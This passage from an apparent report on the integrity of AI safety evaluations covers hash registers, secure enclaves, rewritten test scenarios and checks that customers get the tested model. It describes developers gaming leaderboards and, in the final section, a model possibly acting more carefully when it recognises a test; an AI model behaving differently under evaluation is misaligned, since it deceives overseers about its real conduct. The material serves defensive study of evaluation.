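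Trask and colleagues do not publish the test's price or scores. They say the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, so a ten-hour test would take at most half an hour longer. This figure comes from a 2023 article by the chipmaker Nvidia, not from a measurement during the test. The team found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many connected machines, all of which would need protection.

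### Registering models before the test

A double-blind test hides the weights from the evaluator, so a developer could submit a specially tuned version, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Arena. The developer could also test many versions and publish only the best result. A public register of hashes of the tested weights makes both tactics easier to detect.

Suppose a developer has three variants of a model and must register the hash of each before testing. The hashes and scores here are invented:

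| Variant | Hash registered on 1 March | Score in April | Developer's announcement in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7f3a… | 1488 | Not mentioned |
| B | c219… | 1493 | Not mentioned |
| C | 04be… | 1504 | "Our model scored 1504" |

Without the register, readers would see only the 1504 and wouldn't know to ask for the other two variants' scores. If the three variants were equally good and differed only by luck, their average score of 1495 would be a better estimate of C's strength than 1504. The developer also can't secretly replace C with another model after the test, because the new model would have a different hash. The hashes don't reveal the weights, so the developer can register its models and still keep them secret.

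*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a leaderboard based on this idea. Developers would register their models' hashes on a blockchain, a shared public record designed so that no single organisation can alter it. They would pay a deposit and could not change a model after registering it. Withdrawing a model would invalidate its score, but the record of its registration would remain. A test's sponsors would also register a hash of the encrypted questions, so that they could not swap questions after seeing the results. Several independent computers would run each question, and the auditors scoring the answers would not know which model had written them.

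Huang and colleagues say this would eliminate selective submission, which they define as testing versions internally and submitting only those that do well. Registration cannot prevent that, because a developer can test 50 versions in private and register one. If the leaderboard's questions are secret, though, the developer would gain less than on Arena. It would have to choose its version using other questions, and a version that was lucky on those is no more likely than the others to be lucky again.

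The proposal has other gaps. A developer could register variants through a second company. Independent computers can't run a closed model without its weights, which few developers would hand over, so a leaderboard for closed models would probably need enclaves too. Auditors might also recognise a model by its style, as attackers did in the experiments on Arena.

*TRUST* reports no tests of its proposed leaderboard. Huang and colleagues tested other uses of their system, such as checking the steps in a model's reasoning, but those experiments do not show that developers would register their models or that the leaderboard would resist gaming. An existing leaderboard could adopt the central idea without a blockchain by publishing each hash on the day it arrives. Arena currently relies on a written confirmation from the developer instead.

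### Writing new questions for each test

An evaluator can also make leaked questions less useful by replacing them. The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard from the group EuroSafeAI, does this with 1,188 items from 19 published safety benchmarks. It groups the items by the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The dashboard is not an official EU project.

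*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage test. Each model first answers the published item, but this answer does not count towards its grade because the model may have seen the item in training. The model then receives the same request in other forms, such as reworded, in a more formal or casual tone, or followed by a request to reconsider. Finally, another AI model, Hermes 4, builds a realistic workplace scenario around the request, with invented documents and pressure to comply.

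The dashboard covers 18 models, six of which appear below. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. The last column uses only each model's worst response to the altered versions of an item.

| Model | Published items | Altered requests | Scenarios | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 61.4 |
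| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 16.2 |

Altering the requests changed no model's average by more than 3.5 points. A model that had memorised safe answers to the published wording should have scored clearly worse on the altered requests, so there is little sign of memorisation. But a model trained on the published items might also recognise a paraphrase, which would hide the effect of the training. The scenarios made a much larger difference. GLM 5 and Qwen 3.7 Flash were about equal on the published items but 21 points apart in the scenarios.

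The worst-response scores are low partly because each model has several chances to fail. If a model behaves safely on 90% of versions and its failures are independent, it will pass all five versions of an item only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The models' scores can be compared only if they all face the same number of versions.

### Keeping new questions equally hard

A rewritten question may no longer test the same thing. A human reviewer compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still involved the same harm. Only half of the manipulation items with changed wording or tone did, but there were just 16 of these. Emmerson and colleagues did not test whether the new items were as difficult as the old ones, and two questions about the same harm can differ greatly in difficulty.

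The difficulty of the questions matters most when an evaluator compares models tested at different times. Suppose a model scores 85% in March and its successor scores 81% on new questions in September. The successor may be less safe, or the new questions may be harder. The evaluator can find out which by running a few older models on both sets. If they average 80% on the March questions and 76% on the September ones, harder questions explain the whole decline.

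This correction assumes that the older models had not trained on the March questions and that the new set is harder by the same amount for every model. The dashboard's results cast doubt on the second assumption, because the scenarios lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 21 points and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by eight. Running all the current models on each new set at the same time avoids the problem but costs more.

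Developers can also practise for tests that use new questions. EuroSafeAI publishes its code and the instructions it gives to Hermes 4, so a developer could generate thousands of similar scenarios for training. This might make the model safer in general, but it might only teach the model to recognise the style of Hermes 4, which would raise its score without a matching gain in safety. Using several scenario writers and keeping some of them secret would make it harder to raise a score this way.

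The scoring may also be biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna judge answers to questions that have no fixed solution, and their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, rank first and second on the dashboard. The judges agreed with human reviewers almost as often as the reviewers agreed with each other, but that check covered fewer than 100 answers, too few to reveal a small preference for a judge's own model family.

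### Checking that customers get the tested model

Even a perfect test measures only the model version tested. To connect a published result to a product, an outsider has to know which version the developer tested and confirm that customers receive the same one. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine developers made this possible.

Developers often report test results under a model name that covers several versions. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its programming interface offers a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't say which dated version produced its results. Anthropic came closest to solving this by stating that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of the figures for dangerous abilities in Anthropic's report are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.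 Using the highest figure is a cautious way to estimate danger, but not all of those figures describe the released model.

Even a precise name would require trusting the developer to apply it correctly. The hosting company Replicate provides stronger evidence, because it identifies each model version by a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash during a test, and a customer can later request the version with that hash. For closed models, an enclave could in principle sign the hash of the model that answers each customer's request, though the Gemini tests did not attempt this.

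The hash of the weights would not show whether a developer had changed the system prompt, the safety filters or the rules that decide which model handles a request. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own interface lacks. None of the seven developers with a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running, so a check of the programming interface may not apply to the chatbot.

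Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change in behaviour a silent update. A developer could pass a check on Monday and loosen a filter on Tuesday, so evaluators have to repeat the check. They could send the same kinds of requests every week and compare the refusal rates. With 1,000 requests a week and a normal refusal rate of 10%, chance can produce a difference of about 2.6 percentage points between two weeks. A fall from 10% to 5% would stand out, but a new fault that affects one request in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed.

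Abraham and Bucknall want rules under which the required response depends on how a model has changed. A new dangerous ability or a large change in refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a new filter or system prompt would require public notice. They warn that developers could keep a model's behaviour stable on the requests used for monitoring while it changed on others. Evaluators could reduce this risk by changing the monitoring requests regularly and keeping some secret.

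### Problems that better testing does not solve

Registers and enclaves can protect existing tests, but whoever pays for a test can still influence what it measures. An enclave could have kept FrontierMath's held-out problems off OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI would still have commissioned a mathematics benchmark and owned most of its problems. A company that expects its models to do well in mathematics and badly at resisting manipulation can fund mathematics tests, and neither registers nor enclaves help if nobody pays for tests of manipulation.

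A developer can also refuse to take part. A double-blind test needs the developer's model weights and its approval of the evaluator's code, and a register contains only the models that developers choose to enter. Developers have less reason to join the more they have to hide, so leaderboards could list companies that decline, or governments could make some tests compulsory.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them. Emmerson and colleagues built their scenarios partly to make tests harder to recognise, and they told Hermes 4 not to mention evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score in the scenarios could still mean either that it behaves well in realistic situations or that it detected something artificial and became more careful. Comparing its answers with its behaviour in real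 use would help to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI holds most of the records of that use.
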